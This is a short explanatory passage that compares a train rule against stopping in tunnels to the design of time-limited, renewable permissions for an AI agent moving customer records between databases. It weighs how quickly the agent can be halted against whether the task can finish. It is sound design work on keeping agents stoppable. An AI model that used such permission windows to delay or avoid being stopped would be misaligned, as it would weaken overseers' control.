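At 80 km/h, the train needs 3 minutes and 45 seconds to get through a 5 km tunnel, so a rule against stopping inside can delay a halt by that long. That delay could cause a collision if another train were blocking the track ahead. The rule should therefore treat silence differently from an explicit order. A train that has only lost contact can continue to the exit if its movement authority extends that far, while an emergency stop order can still halt it at once.

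It also helps to check before starting that the task can finish. A signaller can hold a train outside the tunnel until there is room for it on the far side. Similarly, an agent that needs 45 seconds to move a customer's records between two databases should start only if its permission has at least 45 seconds left. If 60-second permissions are renewed every ten seconds, there is nearly always enough time left, and the transfer finishes before the permission expires unless the agent freezes. A transfer that takes an hour needs either an hour-long permission, which means the agent could take up to an hour to stop, or to be split into short steps that each leave the records usable.
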